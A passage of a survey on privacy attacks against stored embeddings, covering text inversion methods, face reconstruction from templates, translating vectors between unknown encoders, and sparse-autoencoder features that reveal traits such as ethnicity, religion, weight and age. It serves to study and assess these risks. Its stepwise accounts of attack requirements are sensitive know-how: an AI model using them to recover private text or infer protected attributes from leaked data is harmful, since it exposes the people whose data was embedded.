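Inversion needs no list of candidates, so it can turn up a fact the attacker had not thought to look for. The best-known method for text is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. As Elaasar and Lopes describe it, the method uses two language models and works in a loop:

1. The first model, the inverter, turns the stored embedding into a rough guess at the text.
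2. The attacker embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the stored vector.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats the correction until the cosine similarity to the stored embedding stops rising.

Both models learn from texts paired with their embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes made the pairs from about 8.8 million public web passages. Training the two models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. After training, the attacker needs the encoder again for every correction. In the strongest setting Morris and colleagues reported, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

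Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitals and spaces.

| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
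| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts are requests containing words such as "disease" or "surgery", not patient records. Many may follow a stock pattern like "What are the symptoms of…", which would make them easier to rebuild. So 47.4% is a poor estimate for clinical notes, which are usually longer and less regular.

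Elaasar and Lopes also warn that they did not measure how often the attack recovers a sensitive attribute. A rebuilt question could be right except for the name of the illness, the one word the attacker wanted. Another could name the right illness in different words and count as a failure, even though the attacker had learned what the illness was. With OpenAI's encoder, the health-related texts scored 97.9 out of 100 on the study's measure of similarity in meaning, but that measure does not distinguish between these two cases.

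The study also does not compare vec2text with a language model that writes plausible questions without seeing the embedding. This matters more for the similarity scores, which any fluent health question might raise, than for the exact matches, because such a model is very unlikely to guess a particular 60-character sentence by chance.

An attacker can probably also tell which reconstructions to trust. If the rebuilt text is exactly right, embedding it should produce almost the same vector as the stored one, so a cosine similarity very close to 1 between the two vectors is good evidence of success.

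### Inverting with fewer examples

Vec2text needs millions of pairs and a new pair of models for each encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a text generator once, on embeddings from an encoder of their own, and then translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's space. To learn the translation, they need some leaked texts along with their embeddings. If the rows of E_V are the leaked embeddings and the rows of E_A are the attacker's own embeddings of the same texts, they look for a grid of weights W such that E_V W ≈ E_A. The choice with the smallest squared error is

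W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A.

If embeddings were single numbers, and two leaked texts had embeddings of 1 and 2 in the stolen set and 3 and 6 in the attacker's, W would be (1×3 + 2×6) / (1 + 4) = 3. Multiplying a stolen embedding of 4 by W would give 12, and the generator would turn the result into text.

The usual score for such reconstructions is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and is 100 for identical texts. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. Vec2text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored below 20 on the encoders where the researchers tested it. ALGEN's generator scored only 54 on embeddings from its own encoder, so weak text generation lowered the score more than imperfect translation did. With a single leaked pair, the attack scored about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, so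 Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they call it partially successful.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked pairs. A small language model proposes ways to continue the text, one token at a time, and the attacker embeds each candidate with their own encoder. A linear map translates these embeddings into the space of the stored vector. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the encoder that produced the stored vector, and uses the embeddings it returns to improve the map. Each candidate's score combines how likely it is under the language model with how close its translated embedding is to the stored one. Closeness counts for more as the map becomes more accurate.

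On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of 26, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for vec2text. Results on biomedical abstracts were similar. ALGEN scored 41 on the same encoder in its own study, where the leaked pairs and target texts came from the same collection. Kim and colleagues gave it 1,000 pairs from a different collection, which probably explains much of the drop.

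The limit of 1,000 pairs particularly disadvantages vec2text. Zero2Text relies on live queries to the encoder, and an attacker who can make those can usually also embed millions of public texts to train vec2text. With that much training, vec2text reached a ROUGE-L of 54 on Wikipedia passages and 86 on health-related instructions in Elaasar and Lopes's tests of text-embedding-3-small. The texts were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Zero2Text mostly suits an attacker who has only a few vectors to read, can make a limited number of queries or does not want to train a model.

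Three other methods differ in what the attacker needs. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trains a stand-in for the encoder on leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, so the attacker never queries the real one. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), or ZSInvert, uses a language model to write candidate texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stored vector. A correction model then refines the result. The attacker can train the correction model once, on output from their own encoder, and reuse it against encoders built later. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains an inverter for each encoder on 2 million texts. After that, the attacker no longer needs the encoder, so its provider would have no suspicious queries to notice during the attack itself.

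All of these attacks start from a stored embedding. They differ in what else the attacker needs:

| Attack | Leaked texts with their embeddings | Queries to the encoder | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | None, if the attacker can query the encoder | Millions before the attack, a few for each text | Two for each encoder |
| Transferable inversion | Up to about 8,000 | None | A stand-in and a text generator |
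| ALGEN | About 1,000 for the best results | None, given the leaked pairs | One generator, reusable |
| ZSInvert | None | During the attack | One correction model, reusable |
| Zero2Text | None | During the attack | None |
| Masked diffusion | None, if the attacker can query the encoder | About 2 million before the attack | One for each encoder |

### Rebuilding a face from its template

An attacker who reconstructs a face from its template does not need labelled templates, because software that estimates age or detects a beard in ordinary photographs can also run on the reconstruction.

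Most recent methods use a generator that can already draw realistic faces, and train a smaller network to translate templates into the generator's input. In *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), this network receives a template and eight random numbers, and the generator StyleGAN3 draws the face. During training, the researchers compare each reconstruction with the original photograph by pixels, estimated facial attributes and template. They also review a method that translates templates for Arc2Face, a face generator, and draws the result with the image model Stable Diffusion. These attacks need photographs, which can be unlabelled, and a way to run them through the encoder.

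The generator has to draw hair and skin even when the template contains no information about them, and it is likely to fill the gaps with whatever was common in its training photographs. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds outside information by combining the template with descriptions of facial features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to get sharper eyes, noses and mouths. Some of the detail in a reconstruction may therefore not come from the template, so a beard in the picture is weaker evidence of a real beard than it looks. The same caution applies when researchers use a decoder to check an edited template.

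Shen and colleagues' results show that reconstructed faces can be misleading. They tested whether a face recogniser would accept a reconstructed face as the original person, with the threshold set to accept 1% of strangers. Four older methods, including CLIP-FTI, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on templates from ArcFace, the encoder the methods were trained on. On templates from other encoders, they succeeded about 1% of the time, no more often than a stranger's photograph would.

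GMoE-FTI is meant for an attacker who does not know which encoder produced the templates. It trains five translating networks, each on a different type of face encoder, and a classifier sets the weight of each network. The attacker needs query access to those five encoders but not to the target. For six unfamiliar encoders, the recogniser accepted between 35% and 47% of the reconstructions. When they were compared with a different photograph of the same person, the rate was 19% to 21%.

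Comparing pixels does not reveal the failures. On templates from ElasticFace, an unfamiliar encoder, CLIP-FTI had a smaller pixel error around the eyes, nose and mouth than GMoE-FTI (0.039 against 0.052), but the recogniser accepted only 0.9% of its faces, compared with 47% of GMoE-FTI's. None of these measurements shows how accurately sex or age can be read from the generated faces. An attacker who can label some templates can avoid the generator's invented details by using a probe instead.

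### When the encoder is unknown

Someone who steals a vector database may not know which text encoder produced it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate such vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have. Two encoders give the same sentence quite different numbers, but sentences that are close together in one space tend to be close together in the other. The method, vec2vec, uses this shared structure and needs no text whose embedding is known in both spaces.

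The method trains a network to translate vectors between two encoders, in both directions, through a shared space. The translation has three main requirements: a second network must be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close together. The attacker needs a large number of stored vectors, a general idea of what they represent, such as English text, and another encoder to run.

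A small database is much safer from this attack. In a test with one pair of encoders, a network trained on a million stolen vectors placed 92% of its translations closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. The share fell to 81% with 50,000 vectors and to 1% with 10,000.

Once the vectors are in a known encoder's space, the attacker can match candidates as before. Jha and colleagues tried this on tweets with 19 possible topics, and the closest topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, depending on the encoders. Matching with the encoder that produced the original vectors did no better, at 24% to 34%.

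Inferring diseases from patient records was harder. An attempt counted as correct if any of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673 candidates, applied to the patient. Attackers with the right encoder succeeded for 76% to 100% of records. Translating between encoders built on different language models succeeded for 9% to 36%, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors. Translating between encoders built on the same language model succeeded for 36% to 90%, but in all six such cases the untranslated vectors gave better results. The embeddings therefore leak some medical information to an attacker who doesn't know the encoder, but a list of ten diseases with one correct doesn't tell the attacker which one the patient has.

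Jha and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage that a thief might lack. They trained their translators on embeddings of questions and Wikipedia passages before applying them to patient records. A thief with only a hospital's vectors would have to train on those, and the researchers did not test how well that works.

They also combined translation with ZSInvert to rebuild 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. For the best pair of encoders, the rebuilt text leaked information from 80% of the emails, according to another language model that was asked only whether any information had leaked. One email telling a man called John about a day's trades was rebuilt as a remark that future transactions "may await John G".

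An attacker may not need to translate anything if the search service that uses the vectors is still running. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes how to identify a service's encoder from the documents it returns. The attacker needs no stored vectors, but does need permission to search, a copy of the document collection, which must be public, and a list of encoders that includes the right one. They send the same query to the service and to their own copy of the system with each candidate encoder, and rule out every encoder that returns a different set of documents from the service.

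With 13 encoders and three documents per search, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions could each identify the right encoder. All 11 strings of random letters could too. Many services re-order their results with a second model, but nine of the 11 strings still worked against a system that did this.

An attacker who already has the vectors can narrow the list of candidate encoders by checking the vectors' length, since at most six of the 13 encoders produce embeddings of the same length. Keeping the name of a public encoder secret therefore gives little protection, although an encoder that a company has fine-tuned privately would not be on the list. Once attackers know which public encoder a service uses, they can run it themselves and use every attack that depends on queries.

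## Finding attributes with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another way to infer attributes without labelled embeddings. It represents each embedding with a few features from a set of thousands. If one of those features corresponds to an attribute, anyone who has the embedding can check for the attribute by computing a single number. But the features don't come with names. Some researchers start from a description, such as "bald person", and search for a feature that fits it. Others pick a feature and look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which could reveal an attribute nobody had thought to look for.

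### How a sparse autoencoder works

A face encoder that outputs 512 numbers can record far more than 512 properties. Each property, such as glasses or a beard, can have its own direction, which is a mixture of all 512 numbers rather than a single one. Thousands of directions can fit if they overlap a little, and the overlaps cause little confusion as long as each face has only a few of the properties. This idea, the superposition hypothesis, would explain why a single number in a template rarely means anything. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions.

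The network has two parts. The first computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, write this step as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b), k).

Here x is the embedding, b is a learned vector that the network subtracts from x first, and W_enc is a weight matrix with one row for each feature. The list z has one entry for each feature, and at most k of them are nonzero. This part of the network is also called an encoder, but it is separate from the encoder that produced the embedding.

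The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from the features that are left:

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in embedding space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's score and adds the results. Training adjusts both grids and b to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers.

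The three invented photographs from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose that b is zero, that the dictionary has four features, and that the first part of the network uses the same directions as the dictionary. The scores are then:

| Feature | Direction | Woman, first photo (2, 1, 2) | Woman, second photo (2, 2, 1) | Man (−2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
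| B | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |

If k is 2, the network represents both of the woman's photographs with features A and C, and the man's with B and C. It rebuilds her first photograph as 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), or (2, 1.32, 1.76), and the loss is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. For the other two photographs the loss is 1, because the network dropped feature D, which had a score of 1. Someone who knew that feature A is active on women and not on men could read sex from a template without a trained probe. Feature C is active on all three photographs, so it doesn't distinguish them.

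The limit on active features may make them meaningful. Because each embedding can use only a few features, the loss falls fastest if the dictionary contains directions that recur in many embeddings, such as one that appears whenever somebody wears glasses. But a direction can recur often without matching anything people have a word for, and training does not check whether it does.

Older sparse autoencoders have no fixed limit on the number of active features. They add a penalty to the loss, usually a constant λ times the sum of the activations, and this makes the activations too small. If an embedding consists of one feature at strength 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss for an activation a is (2 − a)² + 0.4a, which is lowest when a is 1.8. Keeping only the k highest scores avoids this problem and lets the researcher choose directly how many features describe each embedding.

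### Searching for a feature that fits a description

Todorov and colleagues built the search stage of their method, SCOUT, for face templates of 512 numbers. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four face encoders, on templates of about 17 million photographs from Glint360K, a public face dataset. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features, and a template activates 32 of them on average.

The limit of 32 active features per template is an average because it applies to a batch of templates at a time. For a batch of 100 templates, the network would keep the 3,200 strongest activations, so an unusual face could use 50 features and a plainer one 20. After training, a fixed threshold τ replaces the limit, and a feature counts as active on a template if its activation is above τ.

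To find a feature for a concept, SCOUT goes through these steps:

1. The user writes three phrases that describe the concept and three that describe its absence. For baldness, Todorov and colleagues used "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and on the other side "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting".
2. CLIP, the model trained on images and text, scores every photograph in the training set by how well it fits the first three phrases compared with the other three.
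3. SCOUT takes the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest.
4. For each feature, it computes the share of each group on which the feature is active. If these shares are r⁺ and r⁻, the feature's selectivity is S = r⁺ − r⁻. It is 1 if the feature is active on every photograph in the first group and none in the second, and 0 if the feature is equally common in both.
5. SCOUT keeps the ten most selective features and finds the 10,000 photographs that activate each one most strongly, with repeats of the same person removed. The share of these that CLIP assigns to the concept is the feature's concept agreement. A feature with less than 80% agreement is discarded.

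The last check is included because a feature can be selective for a concept without representing it. For example, a feature for old age would be active on many more bald people than people with thick hair, but many of the faces that activate it most strongly would have hair.

Some of the features that passed are:

| Concept | Face encoder | Selectivity | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | ADA-ViT | 0.79 | 100.0% |
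| Animated faces | ARC-iR100 | 0.77 | 80.7% |
| Long red hair | SWIN-T | 0.59 | 84.1% |
| Bald | ARC-iR100 | 0.57 | 99.9% |
| Overweight | ARC-iR100 | 0.55 | 89.5% |
| Forehead dot | ADA-iR50 | 0.50 | 82.5% |
| Grey beard | ARC-iR100 | 0.47 | 80.0% |
| Sunglasses | ARC-iR100 | 0.36 | 89.5% |
| Smiling | ARC-iR100 | 0.25 | 83.9% |

Several of these attributes are sensitive. Being overweight is a fact about someone's health, a grey beard suggests age and sex, and a forehead dot, or bindi, suggests religion or ethnic background. Todorov and colleagues also use a feature for "East Asian" when they edit templates, but they don't report its selectivity.

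The search takes little computing. Training the autoencoder took about 20 minutes on one RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, and each new concept took under five minutes, including the test edits that Todorov and colleagues use to confirm what a feature means. Training the decoder that turns templates back into pictures for those tests took about a day, but an attacker who only wanted to read attributes could skip it. The attacker would need access to the face encoder and a large collection of photographs to run through it once. The stolen templates are needed only for the last step, when the attacker computes the chosen feature's activation on each one.

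SCOUT needs no human labels because it gets its labels from CLIP. An attacker could use the same labels to train an ordinary probe, so sparse autoencoders aren't the only method that can do without human labels. Relying on CLIP also limits the search to attributes that are visible in a photograph and that somebody has thought to describe. SCOUT couldn't find a feature for a past operation that left no trace on the face, even if the template somehow recorded the operation.

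An attribute may also be in the template but missing from the dictionary. Across the four encoders, the average cosine similarity between rebuilt and original templates ranged from 0.77 to 0.83. At a cosine similarity of c, even the best rescaling of the rebuilt template misses a fraction 1 − c² of the original's squared length, which is about 41% for the worst encoder and 31% for the best. Todorov and colleagues accept this loss because they want a compact dictionary to search, and they keep the original template when they edit it. Because of the loss, a failed search gives an attacker only poor evidence that the template doesn't contain the attribute.

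### From selectivity to correct guesses

Suppose a feature is active on 870 of the 1,024 photographs with an attribute and on 60 of the 1,024 without it. Its selectivity is 0.85 − 0.06, or 0.79, as high as the best result for baldness. Now suppose an attacker applies it to a gallery of 10,000 templates, of which 5% have the attribute. The feature is active on about 425 of the 500 people who have it and about 557 of the 9,500 who don't. Only 43% of the people it flags have the attribute, although that is nearly nine times the 5% expected from picking people at random.

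Real performance would probably be worse, because the two groups of photographs are extreme cases. The first group is the 1,024 highest-scoring photographs out of 17 million, or about one in 16,600, so it contains the most obviously bald people in the collection and nobody with a receding hairline. The second group contains the photographs that best match "thick hair", rather than a sample of people who have hair. If the feature were active on 60% of ordinary people with the attribute and 10% of ordinary people without it, 24% of the flagged templates in the same gallery would be correct.

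Selectivity can also give very different features the same score. A feature that is active on 25% of the people with an attribute and on nobody else has a selectivity of 0.25, as does a feature that is active on 95% of those with the attribute and 70% of everybody else. In the gallery of 10,000, the first would flag 125 people, all of whom have the attribute. The second would flag 7,125 people, of whom only 475, or 7%, have it. The published score for smiling is 0.25, but readers cannot tell which kind of feature it describes without knowing the share of each group on which the feature is active. The score is probably not due to chance, though, because with 1,024 photographs in each group, the highest-scoring of 8,192 unrelated features would rarely score much above 0.1, unless a few people accounted for many of the photographs.

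The attacker can do better by using the strength of the activation instead of only checking whether the feature is active. In the measurement of concept agreement, CLIP classified as bald 99.9% of the 10,000 photographs that most strongly activated the baldness feature for ARC-iR100. This suggests that someone who flagged only the strongest activations would make far fewer mistakes, but would miss bald people whose activations were weaker.

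Agreement is a less demanding test for common attributes. If 60% of the photographs in the collection showed a smile, a feature unrelated to smiling would reach about 60% agreement, so 84% would be a modest improvement. Todorov and colleagues don't report what share of all photographs CLIP assigns to each concept. They also use the same phrases to find a feature and to calculate its agreement, so any consistent mistake by CLIP affects both steps. For example, if CLIP tended to label shaved heads as bald, a feature for shaved heads would pass as a feature for baldness.

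### Inspecting features by hand

SCOUT can't find an attribute unless somebody asks for it. Rot and Grm (2024), in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had earlier started from the features instead. They looked at the photographs that activated a feature most strongly and tried to say what those photographs had in common. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, did this on a larger scale. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on Glint360K templates from two face encoders, AdaFace and SwinFace. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, and one training run took about two hours on a faster card than the one SCOUT used.

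The researchers sampled 200 features from each autoencoder because 65,536 were too many to examine. They chose features active on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the photographs. Features active on more than a tenth of the photographs mostly showed no pattern, and the rarest ones had too few examples or corresponded to a single person. Two examiners separately looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most strongly. A feature counted as interpretable if they agreed on what it meant.

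Relatively few features passed, but several of them represented personal characteristics. On AdaFace templates, the examiners found features for infants, overweight people, older men with beards, young Asian men, bald white men and people wearing a bindi. On SwinFace templates, they found one for Arab headdress. No one had searched for any of these. The samples covered only about 0.3% of each dictionary, so there may be many more, and failing to find an attribute is almost no evidence that the templates lack it.

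To check the examiners' labels, the researchers asked 89 people to describe in their own words what the photographs for each feature had in common. The table also shows how many different people are in the 256 strongest photographs.

| Examiners' label | Respondents who agreed | Different people | Most photographs of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 97.7% | 122 | 8 |
| Bald white men | 97.7% | 246 | 3 |
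| Older men, beards | 97.7% | 65 | 77 |
| Young male Asians | 95.5% | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | 88.8% | 41 | 92 |
| Overweight | 59.6% | 87 | 31 |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% | 230 | 6 |
| Large forehead | 16.9% | 233 | 5 |

People recognised the demographic groups easily but mostly missed the details of skin and face shape. But some of the demographic features depend on few people. More than a third of the photographs for the bindi feature are of one person, and the feature for young Asian men draws on only 50 men. Such features might partly detect what a few individuals look like. Rot and colleagues consider their features only slightly more focused on individuals than a random set of photographs, which is fair on average but not for these two. SCOUT guards against this problem by removing repeats of the same person when it calculates agreement.

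The researchers also ran age, sex and race classifiers on the photographs. Of the 256 photographs that most strongly activated the feature labelled "young male Asians", 250 were classified as showing Asian people, 244 as showing men, and all 256 as showing people under 30. Of 256 photographs that activated the feature least, 48 were classified as showing Asian people. These results support the label, but they don't measure how many young Asian men the feature misses.

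Another test suggests that it could be many. The researchers edited photographs to remove what a feature was supposed to detect, then recomputed the templates. When they removed the beards from 16 photographs for the feature "older men, beards", its average activation fell from 1.67 to zero. The feature would therefore be a poor way to find out who is old, because it would miss older men who shave, even though every man in the photographs that activated it most looked over 60. When the researchers removed the dot from 62 photographs for the bindi feature, its activation fell from 1.73 to 0.39. The rest must come from something else in the pictures, perhaps other signs of South Asian origin.

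Features like "young male Asians" combine several attributes, which makes a dictionary awkward to use for inferring just one. If a dictionary has separate features for young Asian men, older Asian women and so on, someone who wants to know who is Asian has to find all of them. Any one of these features would give few false positives but miss most Asian people.

### Voices

*Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar result for voices, using autoencoders trained on embeddings of 192 numbers from TitaNet, a speaker recognition network. One feature corresponded to Spanish. Of the recordings that activated it, 99.2% were in Spanish, and it was active on 95.5% of the Spanish recordings. Unlike selectivity, these two numbers measure both how often the feature is right and how much it misses. The first would be lower in a collection where fewer people spoke Spanish.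 The feature also split into separate features for men and women speaking Spanish. Researchers often see such feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones.

The language someone speaks isn't always sensitive, but it can suggest where they or their family come from. The autoencoders therefore found a personal attribute, and the split features also encoded sex. The researchers found it hard to tell what features meant by listening to recordings, so they used labelled data. They left gender out of their test of how well features could be identified this way, so they have no general result for sex beyond the example of the male and female Spanish features.

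Part of the difficulty may be that a person can glance at 256 faces in a grid but has to listen to recordings one after another. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LISE* that sparse autoencoders are also fundamentally unsuited to voices. They reason that language contains thousands of separate concepts, while people can describe only a few dozen qualities of a voice, most of which vary continuously. A voice can be anywhere between dark and bright, so a feature that is either active or inactive describes it poorly.

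Their alternative describes each speaker's embedding e with only 35 components. It looks for a grid W and weights c that minimise

‖e − Wc‖² + λ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where no entry of c may be negative. The first term is the same reconstruction loss as before. The second is smallest when the components are at right angles to one another and have length 1, which discourages several components from describing the same thing. Wu and colleagues trained this on the averaged embeddings of 5,994 speakers, without any labels.

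They then tested whether people could hear what a component stood for. For each component, listeners heard the three speakers with the highest weights and the three with the lowest, then decided which group new speakers belonged to. Listeners were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that also describes embeddings with a few directions. Some listeners described the voices without being asked, calling one component "young female, rapid tempo" and another "male, creaky voice". The components thus reflected sex and approximate age, although the method used neither labels nor a sparse autoencoder.

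The test was easy because the new speakers ranked fourth to sixth from either end of the 5,994. Listeners would also do very well on any component that had women at one end and men at the other, so high scores on 35 components don't show 35 different audible traits. The third method in the comparison, which scored no better than guessing, uses binary features but isn't a sparse autoencoder of the kind described here. The argument that such autoencoders are unsuitable for voices is plausible but untested.

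Wang and colleagues looked for age, gender and accent directly. They studied audio codecs, networks that compress speech into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. For the codec Mimi, whose vectors have 512 numbers, the autoencoder had 5,120 features and kept 52 of them active. To find features for a trait, the researchers took two labelled groups, such as speakers aged 18 to 30 and speakers over 60, and counted how often each feature was active in an average recording from each group. If these counts are r₁ and r₂, the feature's score is

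s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + λτ),

where τ is the median of r₁ + r₂ over all the features that are ever active. Without the last term, s would measure how exclusively a feature belongs to one group. A feature with counts of 10 and 1 would score 0.82, while one with counts of 95 and 70 would score only 0.15. But Wang and colleagues set λ to 100, so for most features the last term is much larger than the other two and the ranking is close to one by simple difference, as in SCOUT. The counts also aren't divided by the length of the recordings. If older people had made longer recordings, most features would appear to be associated with age.

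The researchers changed the activations of the 30 highest-scoring features for each group and checked whether a separate classifier then assigned the speech to a different group. Changing 30 randomly chosen features in Mimi had smaller effects, so the selected features seem to carry information about the speaker. Selecting them required labelled speech, and the study didn't measure how accurately someone could use them to infer a stranger's gender or age. The shifts were clearest for gender and less consistent for age and accent, which agrees with results from ordinary classifiers on speaker embeddings. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear probe identified gender with more than 99.8% accuracy, while age was the hardest of the three to predict.

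### Text and recommendations

Features of text embeddings are easier to interpret, since a person or a language model can read the passages that activate them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) found that features of whole-document embeddings scored higher for interpretability than features taken from inside language models. They saw feature splitting in these embeddings too, and they grouped related features into families that tend to be active together. If an attribute is spread over several narrow features, someone who has found one of them might find the rest by searching its family. Ye and colleagues emphasise concepts about the content of documents and name no personal attributes.

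In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) studied the kind of encoder used in document search and generated a plain-language description of each feature. An attacker with these descriptions could decompose a stolen vector and read the descriptions of its active features, without having to guess what to look for or inspect thousands of features. If the vector came from a medical note, one of the descriptions might name an illness. However, the study set out to explain how search works and didn't test whether the descriptions revealed anything about people.

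The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* labels a text with thousands of features at once. Users can compare two collections of documents or look for concepts that unexpectedly occur together, at between an eighth and a half of the cost of having a language model read everything. The toolkit could just as well compare texts by two groups of people, but its published uses are analyses of language models' answers and training data. It computes the features from a language model's internal activations while the model processes the text, so someone who has only stored vectors from another encoder can't use it. They would have to train a sparse autoencoder on vectors from that encoder, as Todorov and colleagues did for faces.

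Recommendation systems store an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to both, using data on films and music. The features it presents correspond to genres and periods, such as children's films, horror and 1990s thrillers. None is a personal attribute, although a strong activation for children's films in a user's embedding might suggest that the user has children. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) trained an autoencoder on item embeddings, then changed features related to gender, which shifted the gender make-up of the recommendations. Because those features describe items, the result doesn't show that anyone could read a user's gender from the user's own embedding.

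Across all these kinds of data, the personal attributes clearly found so far are ones people can see or hear: sex, approximate age, apparent ethnicity, body weight, religious or traditional dress, and language. None of these studies found a feature for an illness or a political opinion. But apart from Wang and colleagues' work on speakers, most of them did not look for sensitive attributes, and the studies of text would have been the most likely to find features for illness or political opinion.

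### Measuring everything a model infers about an author

The methods described so far identify attributes one at a time. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes using sparse features to measure how much a model can infer about an author in total. Language models can infer an author's age, sex and nationality from their writing, and sometimes the author's identity, which Gwern calls truesight. Asking a model what it can tell about an author gives only a lower limit, because the model may be unable to put some of what it has inferred into words, and nobody can think of every question. The proposal avoids this problem by using the features without first interpreting them.

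The method starts with several texts by one person on different subjects. A language model processes each text, and a sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into features. The method discards features that change with the subject and keeps those that stay active as the author's "persona". Comparing one person's answers to the same question on different days would show how much of the persona is stable and how much is noise.

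Gwern then suggests forcing one author's persona on the model while it predicts text by somebody else. The model should predict worse, and the increase in its error would measure how much its inferences about the author help it predict. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as an example. Over a post of 1,000 characters that would be 10 bits, so the model would find the text 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times less probable under the wrong persona. Next, the experimenter tells the model the real author's age, sex and location. If this removes 60% of the increase, those facts account for 60% of what the model had inferred, and the rest comes from attributes nobody has named. Gwern expects a few basic facts to account for most of the increase and tens of thousands of subtler ones to account for the rest.

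The essay also proposes asking the persona questions, such as where it is from, and recording the answers as facts about the author. Repeating this with more and more text would show how much a person can write before a model can infer their age or home town.

Gwern proposes this but reports no results. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closest to testing it. The paper uses sparse features to capture a user's writing style from their past texts, then makes a language model write in that style. It covers the imitation half of the idea but doesn't measure what the features reveal about the user.

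In a real trial, features that stay active across someone's texts could reflect a favourite subject or the website they write for as easily as their age. The answers to questions would also be unreliable, because a language model that has to say where it is from will name a place whether or not the persona contains one. The experimenter would need authors whose home towns are known, and would have to check that the answers are right more often with an author's own persona than with somebody else's. The total would still be a lower limit, because a sparse autoencoder leaves out part of what it decomposes.

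The proposal also assumes that the experimenter has the texts and can see inside the language model. A thief with a database of text embeddings may have neither, and could then use only part of the method. The thief could decompose one person's vectors, keep the features those vectors share, and look for the same combination in vectors from another source. This would still require an autoencoder trained on embeddings from the encoder that produced the stolen ones, and enough vectors from each person to distinguish features of the author from features of the subject matter.

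## Whether sparse features extract more than a simple classifier

A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the embedding alone, so they can't reveal anything about a person that the embedding doesn't already contain. They could still make an attack easier by reducing the labelled examples or computation it needs, or by pointing to attributes the attacker hadn't thought of. In tests on language models, sparse features have rarely reduced the number of labelled examples needed. There is better evidence that they help people discover attributes they weren't looking for, though it comes from research on text and not from attacks. The studies of face templates and voices described so far didn't compare how well sparse features and a probe predict an attribute from the same embeddings.

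### The information limit

The data-processing inequality states this limit exactly. Let A be the attribute, X the embedding and Z the sparse features. The mutual information I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. The inequality is

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

To prove it, split the information that X and Z jointly carry about A in two ways:

I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z).

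The term I(A; Z | X) is the information about A that the features add for someone who already has the embedding. It is zero because that person could compute the features from the embedding. The last term, I(A; X | Z), can't be negative, so I(A; X) must be at least as large as I(A; Z).

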